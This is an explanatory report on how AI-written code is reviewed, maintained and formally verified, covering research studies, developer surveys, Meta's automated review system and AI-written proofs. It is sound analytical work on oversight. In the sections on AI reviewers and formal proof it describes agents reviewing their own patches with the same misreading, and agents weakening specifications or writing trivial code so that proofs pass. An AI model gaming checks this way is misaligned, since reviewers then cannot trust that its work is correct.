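| Study | What it compares | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | One feature, written with or without AI assistants | One later task | No clear difference |
| He and colleagues | Projects with and without Cursor | Months, up to August 2025 | 30% more warnings, 42% more complexity |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agents' and people's pull requests | 30 days | 1.62 times the odds of a fix |
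| Xia and Miller | Agents' and people's lines | Up to 13 months | Similar rate of change, 49% more corrections |
| Rahman and colleagues | Agents' and people's lines | At least 5 months | Supervised agents' code lasts longer, no clear difference for Devin |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. The trial fixed the task at one feature per programmer, so it could not show what happens when AI leads people to write more features, or more code than they need. A per-line comparison has the same limit. The study by He and colleagues measured totals for whole projects, which include the additional code.

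Suppose a project merges 144,000 lines from agents in a year where people would have written 100,000, in line with the 44% rise that Chen and Stratton estimated for firms that adopted agents. At Xia and Miller's rates, bug fixes would change about 5,760 of the agents' lines within six months, compared with about 2,700 of the human lines. The rate per line is about one and a half times as high, but because there are also more lines, the number to repair more than doubles. The extra work may be worthwhile if the additional lines do something useful.

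The tools also differ, since people in the trial mostly used assistants and steered them closely, while agents submit finished changes that people may barely read. The trial ended after a single extension, so it could miss problems that build up over many changes. For example, a programmer can easily work around one extra condition in a search function, but someone may have to rewrite the function once it has ten.

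### When nobody understands the code

None of the measures of code assess whether anyone on the team understands it. The trial by Borg and colleagues could not show a loss of understanding either, because the second programmer was new to the code in both groups. In ordinary work, the author usually makes or reviews the next change, and can do so faster if they wrote the code by hand.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what programmers learn while working with AI. In their trial at Anthropic, 52 mostly junior engineers used a Python library that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on the library. Engineers with AI averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%, according to PPC Land. Those with AI did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average they were not significantly faster.

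Engineers' scores seem to depend on how they used the AI assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The study did not assign these habits at random, so the more curious engineers may have scored well either way. The Decoder reports that engineers without AI ran into more errors and apparently learned by working through them. An assistant that prevents errors saves time now but also removes that practice.

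Students forget code sooner when they didn't write it themselves. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs, 29 with AI and 26 without. When asked 48 hours later to recall a line of their own submission, 12 of those who had used AI could not recall any, compared with 1 of those who had not. Recalling a line doesn't prove that someone understands the program, but someone who remembers nothing will have to reread the code before judging a change to it.

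A reviewer who knows the code can tell that a new function duplicates an old one, or that the billing program relies on a rule about short months. If a team has agents write most of its code, fewer people will have that knowledge, and each later review will take longer or catch fewer problems. An agent can explain the code on request, which should recover some of the lost time, but the reviewer must then trust the explanation or check it too. Neither experiment followed people long enough to measure how losing this knowledge changes their reviews.

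### Approving code before the evidence arrives

Reviewers have to approve or reject code before there is evidence of how hard it will be to maintain. At the company that set out to double its output, developers were each submitting 44 pull requests a month by April 2026. If the agent keeps making a mistake that takes six months to cause trouble, each developer will, at that rate, have submitted about 260 more pull requests by then, many of which may have the same flaw.

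Some defects that appear later could have been found during review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches that AI agents wrote to make programs run faster. The researchers re-ran 30 patches that projects had merged, and 9 gave no significant improvement or made the program slower. Maintainers could have measured the speed before approving these patches, but reviewers rarely asked for such evidence.

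Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found came within a week, so a project that waits a week between merging and releasing could spare its users many of those faults. A team can also track which kinds of change need early fixes and review similar changes more strictly. In their data, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same project had about six times the odds of needing a fix, and a reviewer can see the number of commits before approving.

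Such signs are averages and are of little use in judging a particular patch. *Will It Survive?* (2026), the earlier study that Rahman and colleagues built on, tried to predict which files people would later modify. A file's size and recent history predicted this better than its content or whether an agent had written it. These predictions can help a reviewer decide where to look more closely, but they don't identify what is wrong, and a file may change often simply because it is important.

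The delay is a bigger problem for training. A model may make thousands of attempts at a task, and the developer has to grade them within minutes or hours to use them. Projects merge at most one of those attempts, so the others never build up a history of bug fixes or later changes. By the time the merged one has such a history, the developer may have replaced the model. Research has the same problem. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues published in September 2026 on pull requests that agents made in July 2025 or earlier.

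A developer could estimate upkeep costs sooner by having another agent try to extend the code after each attempt, then grading the attempt on how much work that took. This would automate the design of Borg and colleagues and take hours instead of months. It would reward code that is easy to extend in the ways somebody thought to test, which may not be the ways users ask for next year. An agent may also easily extend code that a person would struggle to follow.

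## What programmers and maintainers report

A project's records show who approved a change, but not how carefully that person read it. Researchers can ask about that in surveys, which are also useful for learning about people's habits, how heavy their workload feels and who they think is doing the work. Survey answers are a poor measure of time, since programmers in randomized trials misjudged how fast they were, and can't be used to count defects, because nobody can report a fault they haven't noticed. Companies that sell code-checking tools fund some of these surveys.

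### Distrust and actual checking

Many programmers seem to commit AI-written code without always checking it, even though they don't fully trust it. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 96% did not fully trust such code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. The October 2025 survey covered 1,149 people around the world who had used AI at work in the past year. Sonar sells software that checks code and invited its own online community to take part, so the sample may overrepresent people who care about checking.

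The gap is smaller than it appears from these figures, because Sonar counted distrust loosely and checking strictly. It asked how far people agreed with two statements. The 96% includes everyone who did not completely agree that they trusted AI code, even those who somewhat agreed. The 48% includes only people who completely agreed that they always check it, and another 27% somewhat agreed. Someone who checks everything except throwaway scripts might well have chosen "somewhat agree". Even so, at least 48% of respondents did not completely agree with either statement.

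How much this matters depends on what the code is for. In the same survey, 88% said their teams used AI for prototypes and experiments, and 58% said they used it for business-critical software. Skipping the check on a prototype may be sensible, but the 48% figure doesn't distinguish prototypes from business-critical software.

Respondents also disagreed about how hard the checking is. 38% said that reviewing AI-written code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, and 27% said it took less. These answers describe how the work feels, and they could reflect larger changes or less familiar code as easily as the fact that AI wrote it.

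A newer survey suggests that most teams do read AI-written code but often don't fully understand it. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, released them in November 2026 after surveying 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

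In that survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least 56% said developers review most or all AI-written code but were not very confident that they themselves understood it that thoroughly. When asked what they understand, 58% said they grasp the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

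In the survey, 45% of respondents said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells faster review and so has an interest in that answer, but firms' own records also show longer waits for approval. Since their organization adopted AI, 38% of respondents said review had become slower, and 25% said it had become faster.

The survey also found that 47% of respondents work at organizations where coding agents review their own code. While 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, this only removes false alarms. If an agent misreads an issue and then reviews its own patch with the same misreading, it will flag nothing for a person to verify.

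### Trust that depends on checking

Nearly half of the programmers in the largest recent survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, say they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. The survey had 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered the question about trust.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
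| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

The first group's rule is close to the one in the safety argument, that approval is sound where checking takes little effort. But it is hard to decide what counts as easy to verify. A programmer who runs the tests, sees them pass and merges the patch may believe they have verified it, but the audits of benchmark tests found many wrong patches that would pass such a check.

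People also seem to choose work they can judge. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, published on October 6 after seven weeks of fieldwork, reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Familiar code is easier to check, but it is also quicker to write by hand, which was one likely reason for the slowdown in METR's first trial.

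Stack Overflow also reports that the share of people with some trust in AI rose from 31% to 87% in a year. Much of that rise may come from a change in the answer options. According to ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*, 46% of respondents in 2025 said they didn't trust the accuracy of AI output. In 2026, someone with that opinion could choose "when I can easily verify the output" and be counted as trusting AI without having changed their mind.

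The complaints from 2025 fit this reading. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents to the 2025 survey said they ran into AI answers that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took more time. A person can find a tool useful and still expect to correct it. Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey.

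### Why reading gets shallower

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked for the reasons behind such answers after GitHub records did not settle whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code. In their sample of projects, more than half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. This agrees with the LeadDev survey, where most people said that developers still read the code. But in 40% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the change, while 22% of human-written ones were examined only by the developer who wrote them. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than people's code if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer,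 but less if that developer counts as the author.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for possible explanations in public discussion. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and had a language model label the ideas in a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. They then worked out, mostly by hand, how the ideas fit together. The resulting theory has 26 factors and 67 proposed links between them.

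In theory, reviewers who receive more code can pay less attention to each change, which makes them miss more faults, or spend more of the week reviewing, which tires them until they also start to skim. But developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week, according to research that Houck (2026) describes in *What are code reviews even for?*

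AI-written code also tends to look polished. A reviewer may take untidy code as a hint that its author was careless and read it more closely. An agent's code can be tidy even when it is wrong, so reviewers lose that hint. One practitioner wrote, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones." Similarly, 61% of Sonar's respondents agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable.

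Some reviewers distrust agents after seeing one fail in unpredictable ways, and now read every line, which is slower but catches more errors. The same tool can therefore make some reviewers careless and others more careful, and an average over both groups would hide the difference.

The theory also includes the problem Osmani described, that reviewers have to work out what an agent's code is meant to do. If they can't, they have nothing to judge the code against. Someone reading the calendar library might see that it returns 28 February for one month after 31 January and not know whether the maintainer chose that or the agent guessed. Careful reading would slow down the review without settling the question.

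Skimming can also make later reviews worse, because reviewers learn a project partly by reading changes closely.

Agarwal and colleagues present all this as a theory to test. Their sources are public arguments, which over-represent enthusiastic early users and companies with something to sell. AI may have written some of these arguments. The theory gives plausible reasons for the survey answers, but it can't show how often each reason applies.

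Some of these problems are older than coding agents. Houck, writing in a newsletter from DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers. The size of changes and the difficulty of understanding why they were made were already among the top three challenges in review. Only 26% of the developers said they always wrote a detailed description of their code. Missing explanations are therefore partly a matter of habit, and a team could make review easier by asking both people and agents for smaller, better-explained changes.

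### What reviewers want before they approve

Reviewers say that passing tests persuade them less when AI wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. They recruited the practitioners through GitHub projects and LinkedIn, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by the same researchers, appears to draw on the same 239 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

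| What reviewers said | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Their initial trust in the code is high or very high | 53% | 16% |
| Tests of the risky behavior usually convince them to approve | 41% | 24% |
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases usually convinces them | 29% | 55% |
| They would block the change if a doubt remained | 19% | 44% |
| They run or inspect the tests to verify difficult logic | 52% | 65% |
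| They rewrite some of the difficult logic to verify it | 11% | 21% |
| Unclear ownership is a main reason to stop reviewing | 15% | 29% |

Reviewers say they use tests more on AI-written code but accept them less often as a reason to approve it. Both can be sensible, because a failing test reveals a fault no matter who wrote the test, while a passing test is weaker evidence, especially if the agent wrote it.

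Running tests takes machine time, while reasoning through every critical case takes a person's attention. Wei's remedy was to write good tests once and then check each attempt quickly. If more than half of reviewers still want to work through the cases themselves, the tests will save them less time than intended. Tests that a person wrote or checked before the agent started might persuade them more, but the survey didn't compare these with other tests.

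The answers don't show that reviewing AI-written code takes longer. Respondents selected about three ways of verifying difficult logic, whether AI or a person wrote the code. They also ranked eight review activities by how much time each takes. Running the code ranked higher for AI-written changes, while understanding the description and writing feedback ranked lower. A reviewer who spent twice as long on every activity would give the same ranking, and the paper makes no claim about total time.

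People may also be less strict in practice than they say. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed edit labeled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect edits when the code was more complex. The experiment tested a label on a single edit, while survey respondents may have been thinking of whole pull requests from strangers. Still, it is a reason to treat the 44% who say they would block a doubtful change as describing their intentions.

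The wording may also have contributed to the contrast. One open question was what makes AI-written changes harder to approve, which presumes that they are harder. Of the 225 people who answered, 158 described them as harder and 67 did not. The most common reason given was that AI lacks knowledge of the project and its constraints.

### How the work moves from author to reviewer

The author of a change normally does much of the checking before anyone else sees it. They run the code, try the awkward cases, split a large change into parts and explain the reason for it. Someone who submits an agent's output without doing this saves time but leaves the work to the reviewer, who usually knows less about what the change was for. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls the missing work "reviewability debt". Even a correct change can carry this debt, because the reviewer still has to establish that it is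 correct.

One respondent described a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". On those numbers, the project loses 50 minutes each time, but the author still gains ten and so has a reason to do it again. An optional question about such differences in effort drew usable answers from 128 people, 43% of whom described frustration or extra work of this kind. People who felt strongly were probably more likely to answer, so the share among all reviewers may be lower.

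Of the 239 respondents, 78% had seen an increase in the number of pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Careless AI-written changes from newcomers were a major problem for 26% and a minor one for another 35%. Open-source projects are especially exposed because a stranger can submit a change and never return to fix it, while a company can ask its own employee to do so.

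Reviewers try to return the work to the author by setting conditions before they start:

- 67% want the automated tests to pass first.
- 57% want a clear description of what the change is for.
- 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code.
- 19% apply the same conditions whoever wrote the code.

Reviewers can check some of these conditions in seconds, but AI has made some easy to meet without doing the work. An agent can write a fluent description of a change that its user has never read. Respondents were wary of this, and 65% said they postpone or skip AI-written changes with vague or generic descriptions. To judge newcomers, they relied much more on what happens during the review. A professional response to the first comments strongly influenced 82% of them, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile. But a reviewer has to write those comments before seeing the response,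 so this test of good faith takes up some of the time it is meant to save.

Few respondents wanted to ban AI-written code. If a newcomer submitted a suspicious change, 56% would ask the person to show that they understood it before a review, while 13% would close the change if it looked like unedited AI output. Projects' written policies also tend to allow AI use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a person to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

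Stricter conditions also affect people who did nothing wrong. Afroz and colleagues, in a study of 294 projects that the paper cites, estimate that the merge rate for one-time contributors' changes was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of the rejected changes were surely poor, but a careful newcomer now has more to prove. Newcomers may also learn less from review. Twelve respondents said they gave shorter, more checklist-like feedback or fewer educational comments when a change looked like unedited AI output.

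Companies have not settled who should be held responsible for a missed fault. In the LeadDev survey, 48% of respondents said the person who requested a change is responsible when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, while 14% chose the person who approved it. Kerner reports that only 22% said their organization tracks the defects that reach users, and 24% said it tracks nothing about code review. Without records of these defects, a company can hold someone responsible and still be unable to tell them which of their changes failed.

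## Handing the checking to machines: automated review and formal proof

If people can't review code as fast as agents write it, machines could take over some of the checking. An AI reviewer can read hundreds of changes at once and doesn't get tired. It can help without matching a careful person on every change, because many changes are routine. If a machine approves those, people can spend their time on the risky ones. Where a mistake would do serious damage, a machine can also check a mathematical proof that the code is right for every input, which tests can almost never show. If both methods work, the time people spend checking no longer has to grow with the amount of code.

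### How Meta merges changes that nobody has read

Meta already merges many routine changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that does this, called RADAR. Within a year, changes per developer rose by 51%, and the average change that a person submitted grew 106% longer. If both averages cover the same work, each developer produced about 3.1 times as much code as a year earlier. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. Reviewers fell behind, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

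RADAR first checks whether a change is eligible. The rules depend on who or what wrote it.

| Source of the change | Main conditions | Usual risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that makes the same mechanical edit in many places | Someone has approved the program | None |
| A similar tool that uses a language model | Someone has approved its set-up | Safest 20% of changes |
| An AI agent following a stored prompt for one kind of task | 60 days without an incident, few reverts and rejections, a daily limit | Safest 20%, or 50% for approved prompts |
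| A person | A suitable role, enough experience and a place on an on-call rota | Safest 5% |

Open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law are not eligible. Each stored prompt has its own record, so RADAR can block a prompt that causes trouble without blocking the others.

The risk limits in the table apply to scores from a machine learning model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service. A limit of 20% admits only the lowest-scoring fifth of changes. Parts of the company can set their own limits, and one effectively skips the score for automated changes and relies on the AI review.

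In the AI review, a language model reads the code and sorts every part of the change into safe or risky categories. Removing unused code, adding log messages and correcting comments count as safe. Possible bugs, security holes and large structural changes count as risky. The model can approve a change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, it sends the change to a person.

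RADAR also requires acceptable results from the project's automatic builds and tests before merging a change. Automated changes then wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. A person who writes a change can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

### Are the automatically approved changes as safe?

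By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Its changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

These figures can't show that automated review is as safe as human review, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In a hypothetical example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would cause the remaining 40%, so their incident rate would be about one thirteenth of the flagged group's, whoever reviewed them. RADAR's usual limits are much stricter, and it applies other filters too, so selection alone might explain even a fiftyfold difference.

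Adams and colleagues' calculation may also understate RADAR's failure rates. They divide reverts and incidents by the number of changes RADAR reviewed, but RADAR merged only 62% of those. If they counted failures only among the merged changes, dividing by the number of merged changes would raise both rates by about 60%. The revert rate would then be roughly half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate roughly one thirty-first.

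A footnote gives better evidence. Experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the wording is ambiguous. This addresses the right question but relies on the company's own staff judging in hindsight. Reverts and incidents also don't capture faults that somebody quietly fixes, or code that is merely hard to maintain.

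Meta later relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60%. Adams and colleagues report that safety did not get worse. But their revert and incident rates combine all of RADAR's changes from before and after the relaxation, so the average could hide a recent rise.

RADAR reportedly reduces the median time from submitting a change to closing it "by over 330%" compared with human review. No time can fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that changes reviewed by people took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which makes the reduction about 77%. The median time spent on review, including waiting, fell by only 35%. If a change takes 100 hours to close with human review, cutting review time by 35% saves at most 35 hours, so at least 42 of the 77 hours saved must come from elsewhere. Medians don't add up exactly, but this suggests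 that RADAR's changes were simpler or needed fewer corrections.

Meta could test the system properly by sending a random sample of eligible changes to people instead. If one eligible change in 10,000 causes an incident, Meta could expect about ten incidents in each group of 100,000 changes, enough to reveal a threefold difference but not a small one. Collecting the 200,000 changes would take eight days at RADAR's peak rate of 25,000 reviews a day. People would have to spend more than 8,000 hours reading 100,000 routine changes, at five minutes each.

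The time that review takes also explains why Meta wants to automate it. At five minutes each, reading the 331,720 merged changes would have taken about 27,600 hours. The actual saving is smaller because people still reviewed some of the changes after they were merged. RADAR may well be worthwhile even if it is slightly worse than a person at spotting faults, as long as the changes are low-risk and reviewers spend the time saved on riskier ones.

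### AI reviewers outside Meta

Most of the firms that Chen and Stratton studied use AI reviewers, and these tools also comment on many public projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found an AI review on 248,641 of 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents, or 8.8%. The number of these AI-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 75,000 in the third. People may have reviewed many of the same pull requests, but the data don't include human reviews.

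In 84% of these cases, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. Products don't seem to review their own code more leniently. Of the four that reviewed both their own pull requests and others, three wrote 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own. However, a small number of heavily discussed pull requests account for most of the difference, and those may have been larger. The first AI review usually arrived within minutes.

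The number and speed of comments don't show whether they were right. To judge that, researchers need to know what share of faulty changes a reviewer catches and what share of sound changes it wrongly flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and that an AI reviewer catches 80% of the faulty ones and flags 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 135 changes, 95 of them false alarms. A person then has to look at only those instead of all 1,000, but 10 faulty changes get through. If the reviewer wrongly flags 40% of sound changes, the person has to look at 420.

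Selvanayagam and Ghaleb measured neither rate, but they propose to do so by putting known faults into realistic pull requests and comparing how several AI reviewers perform. The evidence they cite from other studies is indirect. Developers accept only a minority of suggestions from CodeRabbit's AI reviewer, and on pull requests written by AI agents, they adopt AI suggestions far less often than human ones. Many of the rejected suggestions were probably wrong or trivial, though developers also ignore good suggestions.

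*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) summarizes research in which language models wrote formal specifications for programs and other language models judged them. The judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Reviewing ordinary code may be easier or harder than judging specifications.

### When author and reviewer share a blind spot

Adding more AI reviewers is a good way to catch missed faults only if the reviewers miss different ones. Suppose that 100 changes are faulty and each of two reviewers misses 20% of them. About 4 faulty changes will get past both reviewers if their misses are independent, but 20 will if they miss the same ones.

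| AI reviewers | Faulty changes left if reviewers miss faults independently | Faulty changes left if reviewers share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 20 |
| Two | 4 | 11 |
| Three | 1 | 10 |

In the last column, 10 of the 100 faults come from a misunderstanding that all the reviewers share, so none of them catches those. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the other 90, so a single reviewer misses 20 in total. Both columns start at 20, so a company that tests only one reviewer can't tell how much a second would help.

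Shared misunderstandings are likely when the same model writes and reviews the code, and most likely when an agent reviews its own patch. Even programs written by separate teams of people failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Reviewing the code with a different product doesn't guarantee independence, because two products may run on the same model, as Selvanayagam and Ghaleb note. They also cite research showing that language models tend to favor text resembling their own.

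Bhati asks what independent evidence is left if one model writes a change and another approves it. He proposes combining different kinds of evidence and requiring more of it as the risk rises. A risky change might need automatic code analysis, tests from both agents and people, a security check, approval by the code's owner and a trial release to a few users, while a documentation fix might need almost none of this.

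GitHub scans agents' changes for known weaknesses, unsafe dependencies and leaked passwords before a pull request is final. The scanners look for fixed patterns, so an agent's misreading of an issue doesn't affect them, but they can't detect the misreading because they never compare the code with the user's request.

### Proof instead of opinion

Formal verification replaces the reviewer's judgment with a mathematical proof. Someone writes a specification in a precise logical language, and a person or an AI system then writes a proof that the code satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the ones before. An accepted proof covers every input that the specification allows, including ones nobody thought to test.

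Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that nobody has to review the proof. It can be millions of lines long and come from an AI system that nobody trusts, because the checker tests every step. This makes proofs one of the clearest examples of work that is hard to produce but easy to check. People must still trust the checker, which could have a bug that an AI system might exploit, but it is one small program, so they can examine it much more thoroughly than they could examine every proof it checks.

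Until recently, writing the proofs took too much expert work for most projects. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. According to *CSLib* (2026), proving that it meets its specification took more than 20 person-years and about 480,000 lines of specification and proof, or roughly 55 for each line of code. A drone running seL4 withstood six weeks of attacks by expert hackers.

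In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream (Willison, *Prediction*, 2025). Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, and Claude wrote the proofs.

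Fuzz-testing programs try random inputs on a library. Claude proved 239 statements, each of which turns an existing fuzz test into a claim about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof guarantees that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

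| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | The code does what its specification says | The test programs don't crash or misuse memory |
| Size of the proofs | About 480,000 lines, including specifications | About 180 million lines |
| Time | More than 20 person-years | A few weeks |

The times in the table measure different things, since "a few weeks" is how long the project lasted, not how much work it took. But Anthropic's post has 15 authors, and if all of them had worked on the project full time for four weeks, the total would be only a little over one person-year. AI clearly made this kind of proof take far less work.

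However, the libraries' proofs establish much less than seL4's. A date library that calculates one month after 31 January as 3 March would pass, because it returns a wrong answer without crashing. The proofs also don't cover functions that the fuzz tests never call, or faults that arise when several parts of a program run at the same time. Anthropic could not prove the statement for every program it tried.

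The proofs also depend on a mathematical model of the computer. They cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a kind of processor that is simpler to model than the x86 processors in most servers. The same library compiled for x86 would need another proof. A week later, Leip announced a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026). Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Both projects checked the compiled program instead of the source code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

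Trying to prove a library safe was also a good way to find faults in it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security hole in libexpat, a widely used library. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies to the corrected version, so users are protected only once they install it. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers verified critical parts of a blockchain and found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked.

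### A proved sort function that doesn't sort

A proof is only as useful as its specification. Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. The agent could write this:

```python
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the function meets the specification for every input. The proof is short and a checker will accept it. The programmer can add conditions, but a useless function may satisfy those too. The table shows what happens with the list 5, 3, 5, 2.

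| The output must | A function that meets the specification | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| be in order | Returns an empty list | (empty) |
| also be as long as the input | Returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| also use only numbers from the input | Repeats the smallest number | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| also contain each number as often as the input does | Has to sort correctly | 2, 3, 5, 5 |

The last specification allows only one output for each list, so a proof that the function meets it shows that the function sorts numbers correctly. But the specification sets no limit on how long the function may take. If the function sorts customers by age, the specification also doesn't determine the order of two customers who are the same age. The programmer may not care about that order, or may find out later that an invoice system depends on it.

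Real specifications can leave similar gaps. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a compression library with a proof that compressing any data under 1 GB and then decompressing it gives back the original. A compressor and decompressor that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this statement, without making any file smaller. The statement also doesn't cover damaged files, which are a common way to attack such a library. Someone has to think of the further theorems that can close these gaps.

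The full specification for sorting is shorter than most sorting programs, so reading it saves time, but the specification for a billing system might be as long as the code and just as hard to understand. Someone then has to check the specification instead of the code. The maintainer of the calendar library could have a machine prove that one month after 31 January is always 28 or 29 February, but would first have to decide that the library should return a date rather than report an error.

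### Who checks the specification?

An agent can also write the specification, but the same misunderstanding can enter both the specification and the code, as it can when an agent writes its own tests. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, add that rewarding an agent for finished proofs encourages it to weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. They cite an agent that translated mathematical statements into a formal language. A computer accepted the form of 89.5% of its translations, but only 60.5% had the right meaning.

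Some of these errors are hard to see. In one example, an AI system had to translate a deliberately false statement: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45.) The system's translation required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so no case can make the translated statement false, and it counts as true in logic. A reader who saw only that the proof had passed would believe the false claim was correct.

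Another error is to prove something about a simplified copy of the program instead of the program itself. In a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus describe, leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. Nearly all were grammatical, but they scored only about 46% on whether they matched what the code did. For one system, Claude essentially reproduced the description in a well-known research paper, which had little to do with the actual code. The proofs for the 123 libraries avoid this problem because they are about the compiled programs themselves, though the proofs' models of the processor and of Linux could still be wrong.

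A flawed specification can still help find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to ask Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize one of Anthropic's software packages, and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Even if the specification is wrong, a person can confirm a reported bug by making the program fail. But the specification has to be right when someone relies on a proof to conclude that no bugs remain.

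People can test specifications much as they test code. They can check whether an obviously wrong program satisfies the specification, as with the sort function, or run the formal model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare results. Like any testing, this finds some errors but can't show that there are none.

Writing one specification for many tasks also saves effort. The no-crash rule, for example, applies to any library, whatever its purpose. Theorem's *lf-lean* takes a similar approach to translation between formal languages, where the original text determines what the translation must mean. Theorem reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook with about two person-days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

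Machine checking works best when something already defines the right answer, such as an original to translate, a published standard or an older version of the program. Keles contrasts a database, whose behavior engineers can describe precisely, with a user interface, which depends on taste and on what users ask for. A machine could prove that a button always responds within a tenth of a second, but not that users will understand what the button is for.
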